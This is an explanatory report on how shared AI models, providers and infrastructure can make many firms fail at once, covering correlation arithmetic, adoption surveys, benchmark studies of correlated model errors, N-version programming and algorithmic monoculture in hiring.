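# Correlated failure and economic fragility when many firms run on the same AI systems

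## Background: firms, shared AI systems and failures with a common cause

When many firms use the same few AI systems, a fault in one system can affect every firm that uses it at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that several units fail from a single cause, such as a flood that ruins every backup generator in a basement. Economists and financial regulators care about these failures because an economy absorbs scattered losses far more easily than simultaneous ones. No one has yet documented an economy-wide failure of this kind through AI, and much of the literature therefore relies on argument, models and analogies with older technology.

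In a hypothetical case, a thousand firms use the same AI model to approve their suppliers' invoices. The provider, the company that supplies the model as a service, releases an update that makes the model reject a valid type of invoice, such as one on which the buyer accounts for the sales tax instead of the seller. All thousand firms stop paying suppliers who send such invoices. This is a silent error, in which the system keeps running but gives wrong results that trigger no alarm. In an outage, the service stops or returns errors, and users notice at once.

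Suppose instead that each firm had its own clerk. The clerks would also misread invoices, but different ones on different days. These failures are independent, so when one firm fails to pay a supplier, the other firms still pay it.

A cascade spreads through the links between firms, with each firm's failure causing the next. For example, a haulage company that has never used AI waits for payment from forty of the thousand firms, runs short of cash and misses a payment to its fuel supplier, which then cannot pay its own bills. The damage takes time to spread, and it stops at firms with enough cash to absorb it. A common-cause failure can happen without such links, so two firms that have never traded with each other can fail on the same morning. In the invoice case, the common cause would start cascades in many places at once.

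Some arithmetic shows what sharing does to the pattern of losses. Let invoice approval fail at any given firm on 1% of days. With a thousand firms, ten fail on an average day, whatever the cause. If they fail independently, the daily count stays close to ten: its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 3, and a day with more than thirty failures practically never comes. If one shared model causes every failure, nothing happens on 99 days out of 100, and on the hundredth all thousand firms fail. Real cases would mostly lie in between. For n firms that each fail with probability p, where ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two of them, the variance of the count (the square of the standard deviation) is

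n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

A correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 32. Each firm still has one bad day in a hundred, so a manager who studies only the firm's own record cannot tell how exposed it is to a shared fault. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) similarly warns that the collective behaviour of banks and insurers can create risks to the financial system even where each firm manages its own risks well. Regulators speak of systemic risk when failures could impair a whole market or economy.

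### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than AI, and its usual name, monoculture, comes from farming. A monoculture is a wide area planted with one crop, often one variety, so a disease that can kill one plant can kill nearly all of them. In September 2003, seven computer-security specialists applied the idea to software in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report for a computer-industry trade association. They argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was itself a security risk. Researchers now speak of algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers use the same algorithm or model. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to AI agents, programs that use a model to pursue a task through many steps. Many different products are built on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models.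 Hammond and colleagues argue that leading foundation models cost so much that only well-resourced developers can make them, and that if this continues, many agents will probably run on a small number of similar models. Agents that run on the same model would share its failure modes, security holes and biases. This argument is based on how many agents would depend on the same models, not on a measurement of how often agents fail together. Hammond and colleagues also note that newer developers such as DeepSeek had recently produced leading models more cheaply.

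One objection to the 2003 report still applies. *Monoculture on the Potomac* (Udell, 2003) sided with a writer at the technology news site The Register, who held that monoculture is not necessarily bad for security. On this view, the harm came from design flaws in the base product, and the product's widespread use only multiplied it. A sound product could in theory be used everywhere without danger. That is correct, since the damage depends on both the flaw and the number of firms that share it. But it is little help in practice, because nobody can certify that a large AI model is free of flaws before its release.

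Uniformity also has an advantage, because people can manage risk consistently when everything is alike. Geer (2005), in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, saw only two options, to embrace monoculture for that reason or to flee it in order to survive. In the invoice case, the provider can fix the problem at all thousand firms with one more update. If each firm ran a different system, each would need its own repair, though the repairs would seldom be needed in the same week.

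### What firms can share

A shared dependency is a component on which several firms rely, whether they know it or not. AI systems have several layers of them.

| Layer | What it is | What a fault there can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that a developer sets in training and that determine how the model responds | Products with different names go wrong on the same cases |
| The provider's service | The system through which firms send requests to a model and receive answers | Requests fail, or a changed model answers them |
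| Data centres and cloud | Buildings, power, chips, networks and rented computing | Several providers stop together |
| Agent software and code libraries | Programs that let a model read files, use tools and act, many of them open-source | One bug or security hole appears in firms that use different models |
| Data sources | Training data, market prices, credit records, supplier lists | Sound models reach the same wrong answer from the same wrong input |

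Firms can share one layer without sharing the others. For example, two firms may run the same openly published weights, each on its own machines. A flaw in the weights affects both firms, but an outage at one does not affect the other.

Firms with different AI providers can also fail together if those providers share infrastructure. Suppose two firms rent models from rival providers, and each provider's service fails independently on 1% of days. Both firms would be down together on one day in 10,000. If both providers also run in the same cloud region, which fails on a further 0.1% of days, the firms would be down together on about eleven days in 10,000. The region would cause ten of those eleven, even though it fails a tenth as often as either provider. Adding a second provider therefore protects a firm only to the extent that the two providers rely on separate infrastructure.

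The Bank of England notes that financial institutions that build their own models may still rely on cloud companies to develop and run them, and on outside data aggregators for large training data sets. It also describes a case in which many lenders rely on the same open-source model components or data libraries, and an unknown error in these leads all of them to misjudge risk and misprice credit. Data can also link the large developers' models. Hammond and colleagues note that the data used to train foundation models overlaps heavily across developers, and that developers may increasingly train models on the output of other models. Measurements are needed to establish how similar this makes the models' mistakes.

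Many firms do not know which AI systems they share with other firms. In 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed small-business owners who had been through its training programme, and 54% of those who used AI did so through features in existing software such as QuickBooks or Microsoft 365 (The Tribune, *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, 2026). An owner who pays for bookkeeping software may not know whose model it uses. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) covers AI and the rules that require financial firms to keep services running. It argues that when a whole sector builds on the same few outside models, a single firm cannot see the resulting dependency from its own position or remove it through its own controls.

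### What AI adds to shared software

Firms have shared operating systems, payroll programs and cloud services for decades. AI changes the kind of work they share. An ordinary accounting program follows rules, and a person at each firm decides what to do with an invoice that the rules don't cover. A thousand firms could therefore run the same program and still rely on the judgement of a thousand people with different habits and blind spots. That variety limited the damage from any one bad judgement, and firms got it at no extra cost when they hired staff. When an AI system both makes the decision and releases the payment, firms that use the same system share its judgement too. Shelby observes that where firms have given an AI component autonomy, its errors can also spread at machine speed before a person can intervene.

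In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), written with help from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Dwarkesh Patel imagines companies in which AI systems do all the work, including management. Today a firm's growth depends on hiring and training people. If its best engineer were an AI system, the firm could run a million copies with the same skills and tacit knowledge, and spread the cost of training over all of them. It could also copy whole teams that have worked well together. Patel expects management to change most. In his example, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, set the strategy for every product and review every code change, all following "a single coherent vision". A central model would also absorb what the copies learn and send out new, specialised copies.

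Patel counts this sameness as a strength because it removes misunderstandings and conflicts of interest inside the firm. But it also makes the firm less robust. Thirty thousand human managers will rarely all misjudge the same thing in the same week, whereas copies of one manager share any gap in its judgement, and a central model could spread a wrong lesson as efficiently as a right one. Patel does warn that a very large firm risks pursuing internal goals that have drifted away from the market, so profit and loss must remain as an outside check. That check is slow, however, and works best when competitors behave differently. If a thousand firms rent their managers from one provider, they all share the same gaps in judgement. All this concerns AI systems that can do basically anything a person can, and Patel says he is only "25% sure" that his picture roughly fits how such firms would work.

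The risk from updates already exists with current technology. A provider can change how every copy of a model behaves overnight, whereas teaching a thousand clerks a new rule takes weeks, and some of them will misunderstand it, ask questions or ignore it. Hammond and colleagues consider an update that inadvertently connects or disconnects a vast number of agents and applications at once. Shelby describes a failure that is harder to notice, in which the provider replaces the underlying model and the service still answers on time and in the expected format, but its answers are less correct.

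Copies of the same model do not always fail together. The same model can give different answers to identical inputs, as Shelby also notes, and firms give it different instructions and records to work from. The copies' errors are still correlated, meaning they fall on the same cases more often than independent errors would, so ρ in the formula above is greater than zero but usually less than one.

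### How far AI runs firms today

An accountant who asks a chatbot to draft a letter is using AI, and if the chatbot stops she can write the letter herself. When a firm lets an AI system approve invoices and release the money, AI is operating one of the firm's functions. In an AI-run firm, AI systems take most operating decisions and carry them out, while people set goals and limits. Fully AI-run firms are still rare, and most available statistics are about the use of AI.

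The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. The share of employer businesses using AI in any business function was 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026 and 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results from the consultancy Kent Applied. Earlier figures are much lower because until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI use in "producing goods or services". Measured use nearly doubled to 18% when it dropped that phrase, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. The series has another break from 19 October 2026, when the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in its question with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses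 Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first results after the change, but nobody has established that the new name was the reason.

The share of firms using AI understates its weight in the economy, because large firms are more likely to use it. Willison's chart of the Census data shows that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four, averaged over the six surveys to early October 2026. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but 32% when they weighted each firm by its employment. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 20% of enterprises with ten or more staff used AI in 2025, compared with 52% of those with 250 or more, according to IT-Online's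 *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). A fault in a widely used model would therefore affect a larger share of the workforce than the share of firms using AI suggests.

Other counts are far higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms were actively using AI. The Census figure is probably the safest estimate for all American firms, since it comes from a nationally representative survey. Results on how much firms use AI are more informative. The executives in the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and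 nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. These results suggest that AI does not make most of the decisions at these firms.

The Goldman Sachs survey found the same gap within a single sample. Of 2,473 small-business owners, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Among the users, 18% had AI agents. These owners are graduates of a business course and probably keener on new tools than most, so the figures for small firms in general are likely lower.

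The evidence on whether people or AI systems make the decisions is better in finance. Shelby summarises a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024. About three quarters of British financial firms used AI. A majority of the uses involved some autonomous decision-making, but firms described only a small fraction as fully autonomous. Foundation models accounted for roughly a sixth of uses. In April 2025 the Bank of England added that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread production. Both findings are old for this field, and the autonomous share has probably grown since. The invoice case requires only one function, at many firms, in which nobody checks the model's decision before it takes effect.

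The evidence on supply is mostly qualitative. Shelby writes that a small number of firms supply the foundation models and that the infrastructure beneath them is even more concentrated. The Bank of England says that the cost and complexity of generative models favour concentration, as do companies that own several layers of the supply chain, while freely available open-source models work against it. Adoption surveys give little evidence of how concentrated supply is. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI but not whose model it used, so the 25% that reported using AI could be spread over dozens of independent systems or could be firms that would mostly fail together. Even exact market shares for the model providers would miss some users, because a firm whose bookkeeping software calls a model in the background is counted as a customer of the software company, not of the model provider.

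## How often the failures of different AI systems coincide

When a thousand firms run on AI systems from different makers, the number that fail in a bad week depends mostly on ρ, the correlation between the failures of any two firms. If each firm fails with probability p, the variance of the number of failures is the sum of p(1 − p) for each firm and ρp(1 − p) for each ordered pair of firms. A thousand firms form 999,000 ordered pairs, so the pairs contribute more to the variance than the individual firms do whenever ρ is above about 0.001.

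If invoice approval fails at each of 1,000 firms in 1% of weeks, it fails at ten firms in an average week. When the correlation between any two firms' failures, ρ, is 1, the standard deviation of the number of firms affected each week is about 99, roughly three times what it is when ρ is 0.1.

Adding more firms does not remove this spread. The variance of the share of firms that fail is

p (1 − p) [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

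The part divided by n vanishes as n grows, but ρ p (1 − p) remains, so the variance never falls below ρ times the variance of a single firm. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) derives the same lower limit for groups of AI agents. The formula also implies that n firms spread risk only as well as n / [1 + (n − 1) ρ] fully independent firms would. With ρ at 0.1, that is about ten independent firms, whether n is a thousand or a million.

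The value of ρ does not determine how bad the worst week is. A ρ of about 0.1 arises if all thousand firms fail together in one week in a thousand and about nine fail independently in each of the remaining weeks. It also arises if no firm fails in ten weeks out of eleven and about 109 fail in the eleventh. The average and standard deviation of weekly failures are the same in both economies, but the first loses every firm about once in nineteen years, while the second seldom loses more than 130 in a week.

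No one seems to have measured ρ for the weekly failures of firms that run on AI. Researchers have measured how often different models get the same test questions wrong, which is a simpler quantity.

### Comparisons of many models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, covered 349 models on 12,032 questions, and the one from Stanford University's Helm project covered 71 models on 14,042 questions. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, a total of 1,800 pairs. The researchers rated 450 of those pairs by hand for comparison.

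The leaderboard analysis covered only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer. It excluded correct answers because two good models agree most of the time simply by being right. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which puts chance agreement at 12.7%, and the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time.

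Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm. On Hugging Face, where the design of each model is public, a shared base architecture added another 7.6 points. Accuracy mattered more on Helm than on Hugging Face. The researchers' regression estimates that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree about 60% of the time on Helm, and that two models each one standard deviation more accurate agree about 74% of the time. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy raises estimated agreement from about 40% to 45%.

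Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two, so a firm could have bought one as an alternative to the other without knowing that it would gain almost no variety.

For the résumés, the researchers could compute an ordinary correlation between two models' errors, measuring each error as the difference between the model's rating and the human rater's. The correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. This figure is probably too high, because if the human rater misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it well would seem to err in the same direction.

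Kim and colleagues also studied what happens when one model checks another, as when a firm has a second model review invoice approvals. They used one model as the judge and graded the others against its answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same wrong answer. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A firm using such a check would undercount errors, and other firms' models would be likely to make the same errors it missed.

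One hiring simulation comes closest to modeling a market. Each firm ranks the same applicants for the same job and interviews the top quarter. If every firm uses the same model, three quarters of the applicants get no interview, however many firms there are. If twenty firms rank applicants at random, the share who get no interview is 0.75 to the twentieth power, or about 0.3%. When the twenty firms used a random mix of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Any competent recruiter would surely have rejected some of them, so shared error does not explain the whole 20%.

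In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Among the markets that used AI, the best applicants were least likely to find a job when all firms used one model. They were most likely to find one when each firm used the newest model from one of five companies. Those models were more alike than randomly selected models, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants who were hired did best under a single model, because all the firms wanted the same people and those people could choose between firms.

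Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and found the same pattern. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions, while two that are right half the time will match on only 50%. Raw agreement therefore makes good models look alike even when they have nothing in common. The researchers corrected for this with

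κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is zero for independent models. Their version treats two different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its own group. The more accurate the group, the more similar the mistakes. This does not fully replicate the result of Kim and colleagues, since both teams drew on the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

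Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the Qwen model).

### From shared wrong answers to correlated failures

The ρ in the variance formula measures how far two models' errors fall on the same questions, while agreement on wrong answers measures how often they give the same wrong answer when both err. Suppose two models each get ten questions in a hundred wrong. If they both miss only one question, as independent models would on average, and give the same wrong answer to it, their agreement is 100% and ρ is zero. If they miss the same ten questions but never give the same wrong answer, their agreement is zero and ρ is one.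 The 60% from Helm therefore cannot be used as ρ in the formula.

Only ρ affects how many firms fail in a week, but agreement also matters when the direction of an error is important. For example, if one lender overcharges a creditworthy borrower, the borrower can go to another lender, unless that lender's model makes the same mistake.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) put questions from ten benchmarks, or standard tests, to 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a Grok model, five times each. For every pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong, and subtracted the agreement expected by chance. Because exam writers include wrong options that catch common mistakes, the researchers used the other 36 models' answers to estimate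 how tempting each wrong option was. The remaining excess was around 0.14 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 is the maximum, so tempting wrong options do not account for all of the agreement.

Other studies report correlations between the errors themselves. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models deviated on 62 tasks.

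| Source | Task | Models compared | Average correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Mixed questions, mostly easy for current models | 15 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Competition mathematics, open answers | 67 | 0.53 |
| Chen | Competitive programming | 18 | 0.27 |
| Chen | Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0.25 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Judging pairs of answers | 6 frontier models (the most capable) | 0.44 |
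| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | The same | Frontier models paired with open-weight ones | 0.07 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasts on 568 questions | 3 | 0.77 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Fermi questions | 15 small models | 0.64 to 0.67 |
| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | 62 tasks | Claude and Gemini | 0.12 |

Almost all of these correlations are far above zero, but they vary too widely for one typical figure. The highest come from tasks scored by the size of the error. Correlations from forecasting tasks overstate the problem, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong at once. For right-or-wrong tasks, 0.25 to 0.5 is a fair summary, which is enough to remove most of the benefit of using several systems. By the formula for independent equivalents, the six frontier judges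 are worth 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44), or about 1.9, independent judges.

In the main test of the Fermi study, averaging fifteen models did not reduce their bias at all. If the models' biases had been independent, averaging would have shrunk the bias by a factor of the square root of 15, or about 3.9. The random differences among a single model's repeated answers were almost uncorrelated, so averaging those answers removes the random part of the model's error but leaves its bias unchanged.

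Buying from a different company does little to lower ρ. In Chen's mixed questions, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family of models and 0.46 across families, and on a harder test the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Frontier judges from different providers correlated at 0.42, slightly more than two Gemini judges did. The Fermi study found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families. Still, two different models are much better than two copies of one, which matters for firms that keep a second model in reserve. When Chen drew separate answers from a single model, the errors correlated at 0.80, compared with 0.42 across six different models of similar accuracy.

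The correlation of 0.07 between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges suggests that using both kinds could add variety, but it may be low partly because their error rates differ. Two judges with different error rates cannot err on exactly the same cases, which limits how strongly their errors can correlate. The open-weight judges were also less accurate on that test, so a firm that chose one for variety would accept more errors of its own.

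Claude and Gemini are the clearest exception in the table. They were the two best models in that study, and their errors were close to independent, while the weaker models' errors had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. This is evidence against the finding that better models fail more alike, but it comes from a single pair tested on 62 tasks, so few that the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.36.

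Chen also counted how often every model failed at once, which pairwise figures cannot show. On the competition mathematics, all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%. Independent models would almost never do this. A statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%, less than half the actual rate, and the shortfall grew with the number of models. Similarly, ρ does not show the worst week in the economy that loses all thousand firms at once.

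The result rests on only seventeen questions, and the margin of error runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen graded the answers against a fixed key, so a question with a wrong answer in the key would also count as a failure by every model. A few such questions would noticeably change the result.

### Why separate systems fail on the same cases

Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The method assumes that programs written independently will fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in a 1986 journal article, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

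Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides, from a set of radar points, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual programs as extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same input far more often than if their failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for this task.

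Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They generated 69 programs from the original specification, using 23 models, five coding agents and three programming languages. Of the 48 programs that passed the 200 tests, 27 made no mistake on the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

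Most of the shared failures came from the same geometry mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but an obtuse triangle fits inside a smaller circle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and across several agents. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

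Ron and colleagues took majority votes within every possible trio of the 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. More than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which the other two members of a trio could outvote. Voting could not help when two of the three programs had the same bug, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

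Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs with no contact between their authors can fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are hard for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a given input. Two separately written programs then both fail on it with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, with p as the average of θ,

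P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

ρ = Var(θ) / [p (1 − p)]

Independence would give p² alone. Unless every input is equally hard, joint failures are more frequent than that.

Suppose 2% of invoices are hard, each model misreads a random half of those, and no model misreads the rest. Each model then errs on 1% of invoices. Two models err together on 0.5% of invoices, fifty times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent, and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is about 0.49. That is in the range measured for frontier models, although the two models in this example share no data, design or maker.

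If the invoices that confuse models also confuse clerks, the thousand clerks had a positive ρ as well, and replacing them with models adds less fragility than it seems to. Few studies compare models with people directly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares its correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but it takes the human range from earlier research on other questions. The gap is large enough to suggest that the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the correlation between models.

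Different AI systems may fail together partly because their developers train them on much the same text. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets for expert services, cites an audit in which Kuai and colleagues blame shared training text, distillation (training one model on another's output) and the later training that aligns models with what people want. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy in instruction-tuned models, which have had such later training. They also found that unusual designs may not be enough to make models differ. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty alone does not explain why the better models were more alike.

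Ross and colleagues suggest that capable models trained with similar objectives on overlapping data may pick out the same features of a problem. They add that other researchers have challenged a related hypothesis, and leave the mechanism to later work.

Tieman and Markou measured how similar two models' text is by compressing it together, the way a computer shrinks a file. A smaller joint file means the models share more patterns of wording and order. After they corrected for capability and similarity of meaning, pairs that shared fewer patterns also shared fewer failures on all ten benchmarks, although the link was clear on only four of them individually. The average excess of shared failures fell from 0.167 in the most similar group to 0.086 in the least similar. Some general similarity in how models produce text therefore seems to extend to their mistakes, but the study does not show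 where the similarity comes from.

Mistakes in the answer keys could also make AI systems appear to share errors. An audit in the Fermi study flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled, but removing them changed the average shared error per question by only 5.3%, so wrong keys were not the main cause in that study.

### Whether better models are riskier

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models fail more alike, as did Goel and colleagues, and Ross and colleagues report that correlation among AI traders rises with capability. Progress in AI might therefore make simultaneous failures worse, but the numbers so far don't establish this, because the higher ρ applies to fewer errors.

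If two models each err at rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, both err with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). If an improvement cut the error rate from 10% to 1% while ρ rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the probability that both err would fall from 2.8% to about 0.6%.

| | Older models | Better models |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 10% | 1% |
| Correlation ρ | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Both err | 2.8% | 0.6% |
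| Both err if independent | 1% | 0.01% |
| Ratio of the two | 2.8 | 60 |
| A thousand firms: average failures | 100 | 10 |
| A thousand firms: standard deviation | 134 | 77 |

Joint errors become less than a quarter as frequent. They would have become less frequent however much ρ rose, because two models cannot both err more often than either one does, and the new error rate of 1% is below the old joint rate of 2.8%. Joint errors increase with better models only if accuracy improves slowly while similarity rises fast.

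Assuming that failures are independent leads to a larger error with the better models. A bank or insurer that multiplied the two error rates would underestimate joint failures by a factor of 2.8 with the older models and 60 with the better ones. The spread across a thousand firms grows from 1.3 times the average to almost eight times. Firms would see long periods with few failures and then a week with far more than they had experienced before, so a reserve based on the earlier periods would be too small.

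The gain also disappears if firms respond to the better models by giving them about five times as many decisions, which returns the number of joint errors to its old level. Goel and colleagues worry that people will also defer more to AI checks as mistakes become harder to find, just when the checking models are more likely to share those mistakes.

The premise that ρ rises with accuracy is uncertain. *Three Ceilings* assumes that progress removes the errors peculiar to one model faster than the errors common to all, mainly on the basis of the same two studies from 2025. Older software research gives this assumption some support. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each version of a program more reliable but the set of versions less diverse. Improving AI models against the same public benchmarks may have a similar effect. But some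 of the measured rise in ρ could come from the tests. As models improve, ambiguous and mislabelled questions make up a growing share of their remaining errors, and all good models will fail those questions together.

### What test questions leave out about firms

Benchmark correlations are a guide to how many firms would fail once a common trigger occurs, but not to how often such triggers occur. A benchmark puts the same question to every model, whereas firms meet their hard cases at different times, and the ρ in the variance formula concerns failures in the same week. Suppose two firms use models with an error correlation of 0.8 on identical cases. If an unusual invoice reaches one firm in March and the other in June, both models may misread it in the same way, but the failures will not coincide. If a new tax rule puts that kind of invoice in front of every firm in one week, the failures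 will coincide. An update to a model that all the firms share could have the same effect.

The multiple-choice format also makes it rare for all models to fail at once, because a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess it. Chen asked models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. With options, the models never all missed the same question. Without them, they all missed ten (12.7%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. The exact rate is doubtful because some questions may have become ambiguous without the options, and a panel of AI models graded the answers. Still, the result suggests that multiple-choice tests understate the risk of all models failing together on business tasks, which rarely come with answer options.

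The multiple-choice format can also create similarity unrelated to knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. The pattern largely disappeared when one small model was excluded. This part of the measured similarity would not carry over to work without answer letters, such as processing invoices.

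Firms also add their own instructions, records, software and checks to a model. Tieman and Markou note that memory, tools and communication between agents may increase or reduce the differences between models, but they did not test any of these. A rule that holds back any payment above a certain sum would stop some shared errors from causing shared losses. However, widely used agent software could give different models the same fault.

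## Why firms choose the same AI system

Firms mostly choose the same AI system without agreeing to. Each picks the system that looks best for its own work, and the best system for one firm is usually the best for others. These choices can leave all of the firms worse off, even without a breakdown.

### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed this with a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A candidate's true value is the same for both firms, but neither can see it. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or use a vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the two recruiters err independently. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

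Suppose there are three candidates, worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing a year to whichever firm hires them. In the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2 for the recruiters and 2.15 for the algorithm, a recruiter puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm 59.5% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire, in thousands of dollars, is as follows.

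| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 124.1 | 123.0 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.2 | 123.3 |

A firm hires better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then averages 123.3, less than the 124.1 it would have averaged if each firm had used its own recruiter.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. The first firm's hire improves from 142.9 to 146.6 because the algorithm is more accurate, but the second firm's hire drops from 105.4 to 100.0. A second recruiter evaluates the remaining candidates independently, while a firm using the shared ranking takes the next name on a list that may be wrong. If that list puts the best candidate last, both firms miss her. The best candidate goes unhired 12.9% of the time with the algorithm and 11.6% of the time with two less accurate recruiters.

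Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows every driver down because it is in each driver's interest to take it. They prove that it occurs under two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. A firm that hires after a rival then prefers its own ranking to a copy of the rival's. Second, the later firm must do better when the earlier firm's ranking is less accurate, because better candidates are then left to hire.

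The proof starts with a firm whose rival already uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is no better than a recruiter, the firm prefers its recruiter. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent, so two firms using the algorithm each do only as well as a firm using a recruiter against a rival using the algorithm. By the second condition, that is worse than they would do if both used recruiters. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms adopt it, even though they would still be better off if both used recruiters. In the example, this happens when the algorithm's factor is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Above that range, the algorithm is accurate enough to make up for the lost second opinion, and both firms gain.

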